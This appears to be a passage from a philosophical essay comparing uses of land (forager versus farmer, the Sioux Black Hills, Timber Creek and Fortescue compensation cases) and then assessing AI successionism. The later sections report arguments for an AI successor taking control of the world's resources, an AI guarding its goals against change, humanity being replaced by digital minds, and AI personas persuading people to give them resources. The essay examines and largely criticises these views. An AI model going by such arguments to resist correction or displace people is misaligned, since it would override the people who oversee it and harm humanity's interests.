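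Today fewer than 4% of children worldwide die before the age of five. This is probably the strongest argument for modern societies over all earlier ones, because almost everyone cares whether their children live, whatever they think of barns or ancestral graves. But the improvement came largely from clean water, vaccines and better treatment. Hunters can have vaccines without ploughing their valley, as long as somebody elsewhere grows food for the people who make the vaccines. Child survival is therefore a more direct argument for bringing medicine to the hunters than for taking their land.

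Many small-scale societies also do badly when measured by violence. The anthropologist Richard Lee counted 22 killings over about fifty years among the !Kung, foragers in the Kalahari Desert, or roughly 29 per 100,000 people a year. That is about five times the present world rate. Village farmers without a state have often been violent too, so a lower rate of killing is better evidence that courts and police reduce violence than that farming does.

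Widerquist and the anthropologist Grant McCall reviewed much of this evidence in *Prehistoric Myths in Modern Political Philosophy* (2017) to test a claim they find in many defences of the state and private property, that these institutions leave everyone better off than they would be without them. They accept that most people in rich countries now live longer and more comfortably than people in small-scale societies, but conclude that the claim is false for the worst-off. Someone who sleeps on the street in a rich city, or works long hours for very little in a poor one, may eat worse than a forager and has far less control over how they spend the day.

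A defender of modern states could reply that a single loser is enough to refute a claim about everyone, so refuting that claim shows little about how most people fare. That is true, though Locke's condition is about everyone. Unlike the forager, the homeless man can also go to a hospital, so Widerquist and McCall have to decide how much independence counts against medicine before calling him worse off overall. Their conclusion is persuasive for people who lack food and safety as well as independence, and more doubtful for poor people who have access to a good hospital.

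In the comparisons below, the order of two land uses usually stays the same when the measures count almost the same thing, such as grain and the protein in it, or when one use is far ahead. It tends to reverse when the second measure includes something that the first leaves out, such as what happens to a crop after the harvest. The first row for each pair gives the starting order.

| What is compared | Measure | Which ranks higher | Order |
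|---|---|---|---|
| Iroquois maize and European wheat | Grain per acre | Maize, by three to five times on Mt.Pleasant's estimate | Start |
| | Protein per acre | Maize, by two to four times | Holds |
| Maize alone and the three crops together | Maize per hectare | Maize alone, 3,258 kg to 2,933 | Start |
| | People supplied with energy per hectare | Three crops, 13.4 to 13.0 | Flips, but nearly a tie |
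| | People supplied with protein per hectare | Three crops, 15.9 to 14.1 | Flips |
| Cropland in the United States and India | People fed per hectare, by calories grown | United States, 16.1 to 6.5 | Start |
| | People fed per hectare, by calories that reach them | India, 5.9 to 5.4 | Flips |
| Communities in the Ordos Desert and highland Guatemala | Shop-bought goods per person | Ordos, $4,376 to $560 | Start |
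| | Life satisfaction, out of ten | Guatemala, 8.6 to 5.3 | Flips |
| Agta who forage and Agta who settle and farm | Leisure | Foraging | Start |
| | A child's chance of surviving | Foraging | Holds |
| | Surviving children per mother | Farming | Flips |
| Foraging and farming before modern medicine | People supported per square kilometre | Farming, usually by more than ten times | Start |
| | Children who reach adulthood | Neither, about half in both | Becomes a tie |
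| Small-scale societies and modern states | Child survival | Modern states, by a wide margin | Start |
| | Safety from killing | Modern states, in most cases | Holds |
| | How the worst-off live | Small-scale societies, according to Widerquist and McCall | Flips, if they are right |

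## Whether refusing payment for land shows that values cannot be compared

Almost every measure in that table gives each use of land a number, though different measures can rank the uses differently. Some people refuse any price for their land. The Sioux have turned down payment for the Black Hills of South Dakota since 1980, and one explanation is that the value of the hills cannot be compared with money. If so, a settler could never show that his gain outweighs their loss by putting a price on both.

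### The Black Hills

The United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux in the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868, which barred any later sale unless three quarters of the adult men signed. An army expedition confirmed in 1874 that the hills contained gold, and the next year the government tried to buy them. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980), federal negotiators offered $6 million, or $400,000 a year in rent. The Sioux leaders, who knew about the gold, would not sell for less than $70 million. In 1876 Congress threatened to stop paying for the food the Sioux by then depended on unless they gave up the hills. Only a tenth of the adult men signed the resulting agreement, but Congress made it law in 1877.

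A century later, the Supreme Court upheld an award of compensation. The Indian Claims Commission had put the land's 1877 market value at $17.1 million. In *Sioux Nation of Indians* (1979), the U.S. Court of Claims ruled that the government also owed 5% annual interest on that sum, and $450,000 without interest for gold that trespassing prospectors had already removed. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, the total was about $106 million, including about $88 million in interest.

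The award put no price on the way of life that the Sioux had lost. The government pointed out that it had spent at least $43 million on food for them since 1877. The Court concluded that Congress had promised the food in return for depriving the Sioux of the life they had chosen, not as payment for the hills.

The Sioux have never collected the money, which has kept growing. Teaching American History's undated introduction to the case, *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, puts it at more than $2 billion and describes the Sioux as some of the poorest people in the country. According to the encyclopedia article *United States v. Sioux Nation*, they maintain that the Black Hills are sacred. They have also long regarded the 1877 law as a breach of the treaty.

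### Timber Creek

In *Northern Territory v Mr A. Griffiths (deceased) and Lorraine Jones* (2019), the Timber Creek case, the High Court of Australia priced the land and its meaning separately. Between 1980 and 1996 the Northern Territory had granted leases and built roads and public works on about 127 hectares of a small town. These acts ended the native title of the Ngaliwurru and Nungali peoples there, meaning the rights they held under their own laws. They had been entitled to live, hunt and hold ceremonies on the land, but not to keep others out or use it commercially.

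The judges measured the economic loss in the ordinary way for land that a government takes, by estimating what a willing but not anxious buyer would pay a willing but not anxious seller. They treated full, exclusive native title as worth the same as freehold (outright ownership). The trial judge had valued these more limited rights at 80% of freehold, and the first appeal court at 65%. The High Court decided that the rights could not be worth more than 50%, and since nobody had argued for less, it awarded $320,250, plus $910,100 in interest.

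The judges admitted that the test was somewhat artificial, because the holders would not have been interested in selling and nobody could lawfully have bought. Justice Edelman went further. He reasoned that if no reasonable person in the holders' position would have sold, there is no bargain to imagine, so he asked only what the Territory would have paid. Justice Gageler reached 50% by taking the midpoint between the freehold value and what the holders could have earned from their rights commercially, which he put close to zero. That low figure is much like Locke's penny for the American acre, since hunting and ceremony add almost nothing to the price until somebody else wants the land.

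Unlike Locke, the Australian judges then compensated the holders for what the price left out, awarding $1.3 million for cultural loss, about four times the economic loss. Much of the evidence was about Dreamings, ancestral spirits whose journeys shaped the country and whose tracks still cross it. The Territory had built water tanks on the track of the Dingo Dreaming, and witnesses described gut-wrenching pain and shame at having failed to look after the place. The judges compared the land to a single large painting in which each new building had punched a hole. The damage depended on how the holes affected the whole painting and could not be calculated from their area.

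The trial judge set the $1.3 million from this evidence without using a formula, and described the assessment as complex but essentially intuitive. The High Court called it a "social judgment" about what the Australian community would accept as appropriate, fair or just.

### The Yindjibarndi award

In May 2026, the Federal Court of Australia made a much larger award. It ordered the mining company Fortescue to pay the Yindjibarndi people of Western Australia A$150.3 million for cultural and economic losses caused by four iron-ore mines, which the company had built without their agreement. Xinhua's *West Australian gov't to appeal Aboriginal compensation ruling against mining giant Fortescue* (2026) reports that the mines had destroyed 124 culturally significant sites and badly damaged many more. The Yindjibarndi had asked for A$1.8 billion, and Fortescue had argued for A$8.1 million.

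The Yindjibarndi and the state government both appealed. In September, McNamara (2026) reported in *Fortescue third to appeal against Federal Court's native title compensation ruling* that Fortescue had also appealed. The appeals appear undecided. The court last updated its public file, *Yindjibarndi Ngurra Aboriginal Corporation RNTBC v State of Western Australia & Ors* (2026), on 4 December.

The Yindjibarndi, unlike the Sioux, are asking for more money, but this doesn't mean they would have sold the 124 sites for A$1.8 billion. The owners of something that has been destroyed can think a large payment is better redress than a small one and still think no payment would have justified destroying it.

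### Raz on selling a friend

Joseph Raz gives a reason to think that some refusals do show that two things cannot be compared. He argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that refusing to sell certain goods is part of having them. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, explains the argument by imagining an eccentric billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. A friend would refuse, and would be indignant at the suggestion that she might accept. Raz thinks that anyone who lacked these reactions would be incapable of friendship, so the relationship she sold would not be a friendship.

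Raz accepts that people give up friends for money indirectly. Someone may take a better-paid job in a distant city and lose touch with a friend, and few people would say that she had sold her friend. Raz thinks that taking cash to give up the friend would symbolise something different, because it would express the view that friends have a price. Moving for work only shows that friendship is one part of a life among others.

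He then asks what a friend must believe about friendship and money for her refusal to show such high regard for friendship. She can't believe that friendship is worse than money, or exactly as good. Raz argues that she can't believe it is better either, because then she would gladly pay for a friend, and people are no more willing to buy friends than to sell them. The only belief left is that the two are incomparable.

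On Raz's view, whether two things are comparable can depend on who is comparing them. He says that someone who cares more about money than friends is not mistaken, provided he realises that this makes him incapable of friendship. If the same is true of sacred land, the Black Hills and money are incomparable for the Sioux, while a gold-mining company can rank them without error. The Sioux could use Raz's argument to explain why they refused payment, but not to show that the company's ranking was wrong.

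### Chang's reply

Chang doubts that friends must think friendship and money incomparable. Someone who judges that her friendship with Eve is worth more than a dollar has compared them, and this hardly disqualifies her as a friend. Reading philosophy might also convince a person that friendship and money are comparable, and it would be odd if all her friendships then stopped being friendships.

Chang also points out that incomparability is symmetrical. If friendship is incomparable with money, money is incomparable with friendship, so believing that they are incomparable can't express a higher regard for one of them. When people praise a pianist's performance as "incomparable", they mean that it is far better than the others. She suspects that Raz's argument relies on this second meaning.

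Raz mentions another explanation that his opponents could give, and Chang defends it. A friend most wants to avoid trading friendship for cash in either direction, next wants to have the friendship, and wants the money least. This ranking explains why she would neither sell a friend nor buy one, even though all three things are comparable. Raz concedes that the ranking fits people's choices, but denies that it describes how they value friendship. If they thought friendship better than money, he says, they would have to condemn people who pursue money instead, and most of them don't. Chang answers that sometimes they should, because a person who has the necessities of life but no friends, and who could make friends as easily as acquire luxuries, would be making a mistake if he chose the luxuries.

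She also doubts that people are unwilling to buy friends. Money can't actually buy affection, but if a lonely yacht owner could trade God his yacht for a shared history with a friend, he probably would, and he would be right to do so.

Chang thinks that philosophers have mistaken a strong kind of betterness for incomparability. She calls one thing emphatically better than another if it is better and would stay better no matter how much of the other were added. Her friendship with Eve may be emphatically better than a million dollars, but this needn't hold for every friendship. She thinks an imagined, slightly awkward acquaintance with her butcher, with whom she talks about the weather and politics, is worth less than a million dollars' worth of luxuries. In the same way, a people could hold that no sum is as good as the Black Hills and still sell an ordinary field.

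### What the Sioux are turning down

In one respect the Sioux have acted more as Chang would expect. If Raz's argument applied to sacred land, people who refuse to sell it should also refuse to buy it. But in 2012 several Sioux tribes bought Pe' Sla, a sacred meadow in the Black Hills, for about $9 million. Raz could compare the purchase to a ransom, since paying to free a kidnapped child doesn't mean that the child has a price. But parents who pay a ransom do think that having the child is better than keeping the money.

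The Sioux leaders' 1875 asking price of $70 million is weaker evidence that they could compare the hills with money. They may have chosen a sum they expected the government to refuse, or asked for what the gold was worth to the buyers. The asking price was nearly twelve times the government's offer, but such a gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay shows only that the two sides disagreed widely on price.

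The offer that the Sioux have refused since 1980 also differs from the billionaire's. He offers a choice between Eve and a million dollars, but the Sioux can't choose between the hills and the money, now more than $2 billion, because refusing the money doesn't return the hills. Someone who thought the hills worth far more than $2 billion, or incomparable with it, could still take the money, as the family of a man killed by a careless driver can take damages. The refusal therefore doesn't show how the Sioux rank the hills against money, or whether they can. It shows only that they would rather go without the money than do whatever accepting it would amount to.

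The money offered to the Sioux also differs from the money in Raz's argument. Chang takes the argument to be about money for things like cars and cruises, and sets aside money for a life-saving operation, since that money has the value of the life it saves. Two billion dollars could pay for a lot of medical care and housing for poor people, so turning it down is a harder choice than turning down the billionaire. A person could be a loyal friend to Eve and still not know whether the Sioux should accept the money.

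Accepting the award might amount to agreeing to a sale after the fact. Suppose a stranger takes a bicycle from someone's garden and leaves a fair price on the doorstep. The owner may send the money back even if she had been planning to sell the bicycle for less, because she denies that he was entitled to buy it without asking. Her refusal is not evidence of what the bicycle is worth to her, or of whether bicycles and money are comparable. The Sioux have a similar complaint, since the treaty required signatures from three quarters of the men and the government got them from a tenth.

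In court, the Sioux conceded that Congress had the power to take the hills and argued only that it had to pay for them. This counts only slightly against reading their refusal as a denial of the right to buy, because the concession was about American law, in a case about compensation. People can accept that a government had the legal power to do something and still think it had no right to do it.

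At Timber Creek, too, some of the holders' complaints were about permission. One witness said nobody can "just walk into any European's little block of land" and do as they like. He objected to council buildings on a Spider Dreaming site, and said if anyone had asked, the holders would have sent the builders well away from it, such as near the football oval.

The army did ask before it built a bridge outside the town. A senior man rejected the first site it proposed, which was near a Dingo Dreaming place. He accepted a second site, although he worried that the bridge might still interfere with the Fish Dreaming. The holders received compensation in 2003. Because the army had respected their right to refuse, the first refusal must have been about the place itself. By accepting the second site, the senior man showed that he could rank one harm to the country below another. Raz could still call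 this an indirect exchange, like moving away for a job, because the army was paying for a bridge and nobody had sold a Dreaming.

The same witness spoke about a builder who had damaged another Dingo Dreaming site with a concrete causeway and later died in a car accident. He said the builder would have had to pay if he had lived, "But that wouldn't fix the Dreaming up." In this view, a person can owe money for damage that money doesn't repair. Similarly, some of the holders' own contracts with businesses provided for payments if a company damaged a sacred site, but could also require the company to repair the damage, so the payment did not buy permission to destroy the site.

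### What the judges measured

A court award doesn't show that land and money share a common measure, even if refusing payment doesn't show that they are incomparable. The $17.1 million awarded for the Black Hills was an estimate of what buyers would have paid in 1877, and it didn't account for the hills' importance to the Sioux. Most of the later total was interest, and the amount depended on a legal convention. The court allowed simple interest, which brought the award to about $106 million by 1980. Compound interest at the same rate would have brought it to about $2.6 billion.

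The $1.3 million at Timber Creek is better evidence, because it was intended to cover what the land meant to its holders. But the law required compensation on just terms, so the judges had to name a figure or pay nothing for that loss. The higher courts left the figure unchanged in two appeals, while lowering the percentage for economic loss each time. They did not measure the cultural loss again. They asked only whether the sum was so high that it had to be wrong, and might have accepted a somewhat different sum, so the unchanged figure does not show that judges can measure cultural loss more reliably than the value of land.

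In the Yindjibarndi case, one side's figure was more than 200 times the other's. Some of that gap may be ordinary exaggeration in a lawsuit, and the figures cover economic as well as cultural loss. Still, a gap that large would be surprising if there were an accepted unit for such losses.

Courts may nonetheless become more consistent in what they award. The High Court noted that it had no range of comparable cases to guide it, as judges have in criminal sentencing. As awards accumulate, judges will be able to say that one people's loss was worse than another's and should receive more, just as they give longer sentences for worse crimes without supposing that burglaries and years in prison can be measured in the same unit. Consistent awards would be good evidence that people can rank losses of land, which is enough to make those losses comparable with each other. They would not show how much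 money would make up for losing the land. A mining company that pays such an award in full has paid what it legally owes, but it can't infer that the holders are no worse off. It would have to show that before claiming that the mine was the better use by the holders' standards too.

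## Whether an AI successor's idea of better use would only express its own values

A mining company's directors and the people whose land it digs up are all human, so they share some standards, such as wanting their children to survive. An AI successor, meaning an AI system or population that would take control of resources and the future from humanity, might share none of them. Some writers and technologists still think people should welcome one, a view called successionism. Its supporters often argue that a successor would make better use of the planet's energy and materials, doing more good with them than people do.

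The argument would be worthless if "more good" meant only "more of what the successor wants", because almost any creature is good at using resources for its own purposes. For example, beavers would make better use of the valley than hunters or settlers if the standard were the number of dams.

### Intelligence and goals

An agent that plans ahead predicts the result of each possible action, ranks the results by its goals, and takes the action with the highest-ranked result. When it judges that one use of the valley is better than another, it is applying those goals. A more intelligent agent would predict the results more accurately, but would not obviously have better goals.

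In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and "final goal" to mean something an agent pursues for its own sake. He imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. If this AI took over the valley, it might fill the land with computers for keeping the count, and both hunting and farming would be a waste by its standard.

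A highly intelligent agent might not want what is truly good, even if it worked out what that was. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, the agent could believe something was good and have no desire to pursue it. Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or it might be highly intelligent and never acquire those beliefs.

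He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will come on a Tuesday. The man would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be extremely good at arranging for his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. Bostrom thinks people might be able to predict an AI's goals from its designers' intentions, if the designers were competent, or from a human brain, if the AI was copied from one. A successor might therefore have familiar goals. But its greater intelligence would be no reason to trust its ranking of uses, just as the settlers' skill at ploughing was no reason to think food was the right measure.

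A ranking based on the successor's own standard wouldn't necessarily express only the successor's values. A doctor who ranks treatments by how many children they save is using her own standard, but there are reasons to accept it besides the fact that she holds it. The same might be true of a successor's standard. It might be correct, or already accepted by people, or come from nature.

### Discovering the right standard

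If there is a privileged standard, a mind that reasons better than people do might find it, as a better mathematician might find a proof others had missed. Sidgwick's principle of equal concern for everyone's good is an obvious candidate, since its defenders think people grasp it by reasoning. An AI has no relatives to favour, so impartiality might be easier for it than for people.

But an agent could find a standard without adopting it. Bostrom says that even if there were objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understood them would act on them, an agent could plan superbly and still lack whatever further ability it takes to understand them. It would also have a reason to keep its present goals. If the sand-counter came to care about welfare instead, it would count less sand, so it should prevent the change if it wants to achieve its present goal.

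Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as an agent that wants to change its own goals so that it acts from compassion. Designers could similarly try to build an AI whose goal is to find the right standard and follow it. This seems the most promising way for a successor to get the standard right, but it depends on the designers' success as well as the AI's intelligence.

People would then need a way to tell whether the AI had found the right standard. They can check a proof line by line, but they usually test a moral theory by asking whether it gives acceptable results in familiar cases, and they judge those results by standards they already have. They would learn little if the AI said that kindness is good, and they would conclude that it had made a mistake if it said that sand-counting is the best use of the valley. It would be harder to judge a surprising conclusion supported by reasons that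 sound good.

Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy. He notes that some personas of ChatGPT 4o have already persuaded people to give them resources and to campaign for AI rights. If a successor convinced people, that would therefore be weak evidence that it was right. Its reasons would deserve more trust if people could follow them without its help and still found them convincing years later.

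### Two meanings of "better"

A successor might also have a different concept of "better". Suppose AI systems have a word that they use to guide their choices, much as people use "better". They pursue whatever they apply the word to and criticise one another for falling short. But they apply it to whatever makes a place more orderly, while people apply "better" to what makes lives go well. If the systems call a data centre a better use of the valley than hunting and people deny it, it is unclear whether the two sides disagree.

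The philosopher Matti Eklund examines questions of this kind in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). If the meaning of "better" depends on what its speakers apply it to, the AI systems' word means something like "more orderly". Both sides may then be right, because they mean different things by "better". If the meaning depends on the word's role in guiding choices, both sides mean the same thing, and at least one of them is wrong.

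The first possibility raises a problem for anyone who believes in a privileged standard. There could be a fact about what is better in the human sense, which holds whatever anyone values, and an equally firm fact about what is better in the AI systems' sense, but neither fact would determine which sense to live by. Asking which concept one ought to use may not settle the matter, because "ought" is the same kind of word and the AI systems may have their own version of it. To avoid this problem, the believer has to show either that a word's role fixes its meaning or that one set of concepts is privileged as well as one standard.

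Chang's rule that every comparison needs a covering value would clear up the misunderstanding. People could say that hunting is better for the lives in the valley, the AI systems could say that a data centre is better for orderliness, and each side could accept the other's statement. But they would still want the valley for different things, and agreeing on both statements wouldn't settle who should have it.

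### More welfare from the same energy

If an AI successor did better by a standard that people already hold, it wouldn't need to discover a new standard or share every human concept. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that this could happen with welfare. They assume that suitably designed AI systems could be conscious and have interests that matter morally. They call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own wellbeing.

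Suppose, as in one of their examples, that the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. A year of that person's energy could then sustain 120 digital minds for a year. The table adds invented scores for how well a year of life goes.

| What the energy supports | Years of life | Welfare in each year | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 8 | 8 |
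| Digital minds with equally good lives | 120 | 8 | 960 |
| Digital minds with lives a quarter as good | 120 | 2 | 240 |

The digital minds produce more total welfare than the person even if their lives are much worse. They might still rank higher if we doubt that they are conscious. If there were only a 1% chance that the minds in the second row felt anything, their expected welfare would be 9.6, compared with the person's 8. But someone who ranks uses by average welfare would prefer the person to the minds in the third row.

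Shulman and Bostrom offer the ratio of 120 to 1 only as an illustration. It is close to Locke's hundred to one for cultivated land, which wasn't a measurement either. Shulman and Bostrom expect the real ratio to be large because computer hardware is likely to become much cheaper than supporting a human body, and because digital minds would not need housing or suffer from disease and ageing. This is plausible if digital minds can be conscious without enormous amounts of computing, but nobody knows how much computing consciousness would take.

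They also argue that digital minds could do better than humans on every common theory of welfare. Evolution shaped human feelings to promote reproduction, not happiness, so people get bored and tire of their pleasures. Designers could leave these limits out, and might also make pleasures as intense as the worst human pains. Evolution may have made pain the stronger feeling because an animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal offers a gain on that scale.

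On the desire theory, designers could make minds that want things that are easy to provide. On the objective-list theory, digital minds might have more knowledge, greater achievements and deeper friendships than people can. Digital minds could therefore be better off than people on all three theories, whereas the young woman at the trading post found that hunting was better judged by pleasure and farming was better judged by desire.

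But the desire theory seems to make the successor's case too easily. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. It already has everything it wants, but it is hard to believe that the best use of the valley is to run as many such minds as possible. A desire theorist could refuse to count trivial desires, but would then need a standard for which desires are worth satisfying. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could probably meet such a standard too, by wanting love, knowledge and achievement and finding them in virtual worlds.

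*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper confuses an individual's advantage with a population's. Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries as individuals, but one of their reasons for expecting them is that digital minds could multiply until they greatly outnumber people. A huge population can have a strong claim to resources even if no member benefits more from them than a person would. The criticism of that reason is fair, and the difference matters to anyone who would give up a field to one person in desperate need but not to a crowd who would each gain slightly.

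In the energy example, however, each mind with an equally good life has an individual advantage, because it uses a 120th of the energy that the person does. Shulman and Bostrom also think that fewer minds could run faster on the same hardware. Hardware that runs ten minds might instead run one about ten times as fast, so that it would experience ten years of life in one calendar year.

### The utility monster and the basic income

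Nozick imagined beings like this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* as an objection to utilitarianism. His "utility monsters" gain enormously more from any sacrifice than others lose by it, so the theory seems to require sacrificing everyone "in the monster's maw". Parfit replied that it is hard to imagine one life millions of times better than the best human life. But he thought large numbers of ordinary lives, which are easier to imagine, could lead to a similar result.

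Shulman and Bostrom accept that a simple utilitarian who shared the world with super-beneficiaries ought to give them everything, and let humanity die out once people were no longer useful. Nozick and a committed utilitarian could agree on all the numbers in the table and still draw opposite conclusions from this. Nozick would take it as a reason to reject total welfare as the standard, while the utilitarian would take it as a discovery about the best use of resources.

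People who reject utilitarianism might face a similar conflict. Suppose a government divides 2,000 units of income equally among 1,000 people, each of whom needs one unit to live. It then extends the scheme to 119,000 digital minds, each of which needs a 120th of a unit. Every recipient now gets a 60th of a unit, which is twice what a digital mind needs and far too little for a person. The government could avoid this by paying people more or by limiting how many digital minds anyone may create. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the first policy conflicts with equal treatment and the second would violate reproductive freedom if the government applied it to people.

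Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and people get 0.01%. By total welfare, this is almost as good as giving digital minds everything. It could also be very good for people, because Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to create astronomical wealth. If total wealth became a million times what it is now, 0.01% would be a hundred times everything people have today. The compromise would then be better than the present by both total welfare and people's material comfort.

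That result is impressive, but it covers only those two standards. In Cohen's example, B had more wheat after A took the land but had to work under A's direction. People living on 0.01% of the world's resources might similarly have little say in how the rest of the world was run. They would also depend on the digital minds to keep the bargain. Shulman and Bostrom think it is harder to keep one side from trampling the other than to describe a future in which both do well.

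### Shiller's defence of replacement

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, goes further and argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction once people can create artificial beings with significantly better lives, "at a more efficient use of our resources". He assumes that such beings could have every morally relevant trait that people have, including consciousness, and that their designers could avoid giving them human vices.

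Shiller starts from the widely shared view that people should not benefit themselves a little by doing far greater harm to future generations, as they might by continuing to warm the climate. Doing so seems wrong even if it also changes who will be born. He sees no good reason to accept this view but deny that people should accept a fairly small loss to make future lives much better. He concludes that if artificial beings would live much better than human children on the same land and energy, the generous choice is to make the artificial beings the next generation.

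Shiller rules out force and suicide. People could have fewer children in each generation, and he doesn't think anyone should stop those who want children from having them. He would accept a few small human communities for the sake of diversity. He also says readers may take the argument as a reductio, a reason to reject at least one of its assumptions.

Applied to the valley, the argument implies that if farmers' children would live much better than hunters' children, the hunters should gradually stop having children and leave the land to the farmers. Nobody would force them, but most people would still think the hunters lost something important if their people came to an end. Shiller treats the wish for humanity to continue as an attachment that can bias people, like favouring one's own race. If it is only a bias, the hunters may lose little by being replaced. But if the end of one's people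 is a real loss, they would lose a great deal, and his principle no longer clearly applies.

By the same argument, the successors should also make way if someone designed artificial beings with still better lives. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to push towards something like this, with owners deleting obsolete minds and running newer ones on the same hardware. A defender of replacement could accept that the successors should be replaced in turn, but then their claim to the future would be no more secure than humanity's.

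If an AI successor produced more welfare, its use of resources would be better by a standard other than its own, even if it didn't care about welfare. This is a good answer to the charge that "better use" must mean whatever the successor wants, but it supports only successors that would actually produce the welfare. An AI that wanted only to count sand would have no reason to run happy minds on hardware it could use for counting. An argument for a world full of flourishing digital minds therefore doesn't justify giving way to whichever AI happens to take control.

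### Standards taken from nature

Effective accelerationists, who want technology and especially AI to advance faster, claim support from physics. In a statement of their principles quoted by Kulveit, a writer who uses the name Beff Jezos says that matter tends to adapt to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder). Jezos adds that the universe strongly favours futures in which matter has done more of this, and that one aim of the movement is to help the process along. By this measure, a successor that harnessed many stars would make better use of the universe than people living on one planet.

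Even if the physics is right, it doesn't follow that people should help. Rivers tend to flood valleys, but nobody thinks this is a reason to breach a dam. An accelerationist could reply that civilisations that capture more energy are more likely to survive. That may be true, but the argument then depends on the value of survival, and people who want humanity to survive have no reason to hand over to something else. The statement's author also chose this tendency from many others, such as the tendency of species to go extinct and of stars to burn out, which few people propose speeding up.

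Daniel Faggella, the host of the podcast *The Trajectory*, asks researchers and policymakers how to define and create a "worthy successor" to humanity. In his own essays, he says it should be conscious and keep developing new abilities and forms of value without limit. This standard is much more attractive than maximising entropy. Requiring consciousness rules out a sand-counter that feels nothing, and requiring open-ended growth rules out a world that runs one pleasant experience forever.

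But Faggella, not nature, chose these two traits as the ones that matter, presumably because he values them. Plenty of natural processes are neither conscious nor open-ended, and people don't admire an algal bloom for growing as fast as it can. He also describes a worthy successor as one that people would gladly prefer to have in charge, which makes human preferences part of the test.

If the successor created forms of value that people could not understand, people could not check whether these were valuable or only strange. Faggella could answer that a mouse can't appreciate music either. But someone who understands both mice and music can make that comparison, while people would have to accept the comparison between themselves and the successor on trust.

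Such choices are easy to overlook because people often leave their values unstated when they argue about AI. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. Speakers left 42.5% of their premises about what is desirable unstated, the highest share of any type, compared with about 9% of their premises about current facts. These percentages are estimates, because the models reconstructed the unstated premises on the assumption that each speaker was coherent.

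The researchers also found that disputes about whether AI threatens human survival were mostly about forecasts and causes. Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is exaggerated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can keep superintelligent AI under control, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. Successionists who would accept extinction disagree with both men about values, so they have to state their own.

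### Williams on the human prejudice

A successionist might say that a future full of AI would be better from the point of view of the universe, even if it looks worse to people. Bernard Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, denies that there is any such point of view. He thinks people who find human life absurd because the universe is so vast wrongly suppose that there is a test of cosmic importance, which human activities fail. If there is no cosmic point of view, people's activities can't be unimportant from it, and they are plainly important from the human one.

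Williams therefore sees no error in caring more about human beings than about other creatures. Someone who does so need only claim that humans matter more to us, not that they matter more, full stop. He doubts that anyone can make sense of one kind of creature's flourishing being simply better. Even if someone could, it isn't clear why that kind should be us, since few things in evolution are as amazing as the variety of insects. By the same reasoning, a successor's complexity or intelligence would not make it better, full stop, for the successor to replace people.

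Critics say that preferring humans is a prejudice like racism. Williams replies that racists who had to justify themselves usually offered further reasons, such as false claims about other people's intelligence, but someone who hears that there are human beings in a burning building needs no further reason to try to save them. Williams admits that this doesn't prove that the preference isn't a prejudice, because a critic could say that it is a prejudice so deep that nobody can give reasons for it.

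Shulman and Bostrom also urge caution, because people have used similar claims of special status to justify oppressing other groups. They endorse the principle that beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. If people prefer their own kind because of shared social ties, their preference may also include some AI systems, since they may have closer ties to an AI they work with than to a stranger on another continent.

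Course notes on Williams's essay, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, raise a different objection, that a person who thinks humans are no more important than other creatures is also judging from a human point of view. This seems right, and it limits Williams's argument. The argument defeats a successionist who says that AI would be better for the universe, but not Shiller, who appeals to welfare and to fairness between generations, which many people already care about.

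Williams allows for other intelligent creatures whose view of human activities we could respect. At the end of the essay, he imagines that such creatures arrive, fair-minded and benevolent, and want to manage human affairs for the better. He thinks people would then have to ask which side they were on. Loyalty to humanity explains why someone might resist a takeover even by superior beings, much as the hunters might resist well-meaning settlers. But it doesn't show that resisting would lead to a better result, and someone could side with humanity and still admit that the newcomers would run things better.

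### Keeping one's goals without proving them best

Some opponents of successionism say that people are entitled to their goals without having to defend them in "objective" language. On this view, people may want a human future without proving that it would be the best use of the galaxy. Most people think about their own property this way. Susette Kelo could object to losing her house without showing that living in it was better than building a hotel there.

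The view is a good answer to someone who infers that a successor may take over because it would do better. But it is a poor way to decide who gets what, because anyone can use it. The settlers wanted the valley too, and a sand-counter could say that it wants to count sand and owes nobody a justification. If everyone may pursue their own goals, the strongest will usually win, and a successor might be much stronger than people.

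The view favours the present holders only if it adds a principle, such as one about consent. Kulveit suggests one when he says that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that the main ways to replace humanity against their wishes are force and trickery, neither of which makes the replacement right. This objection concerns how a successor would take over, and it applies whether or not the successor would use resources better.

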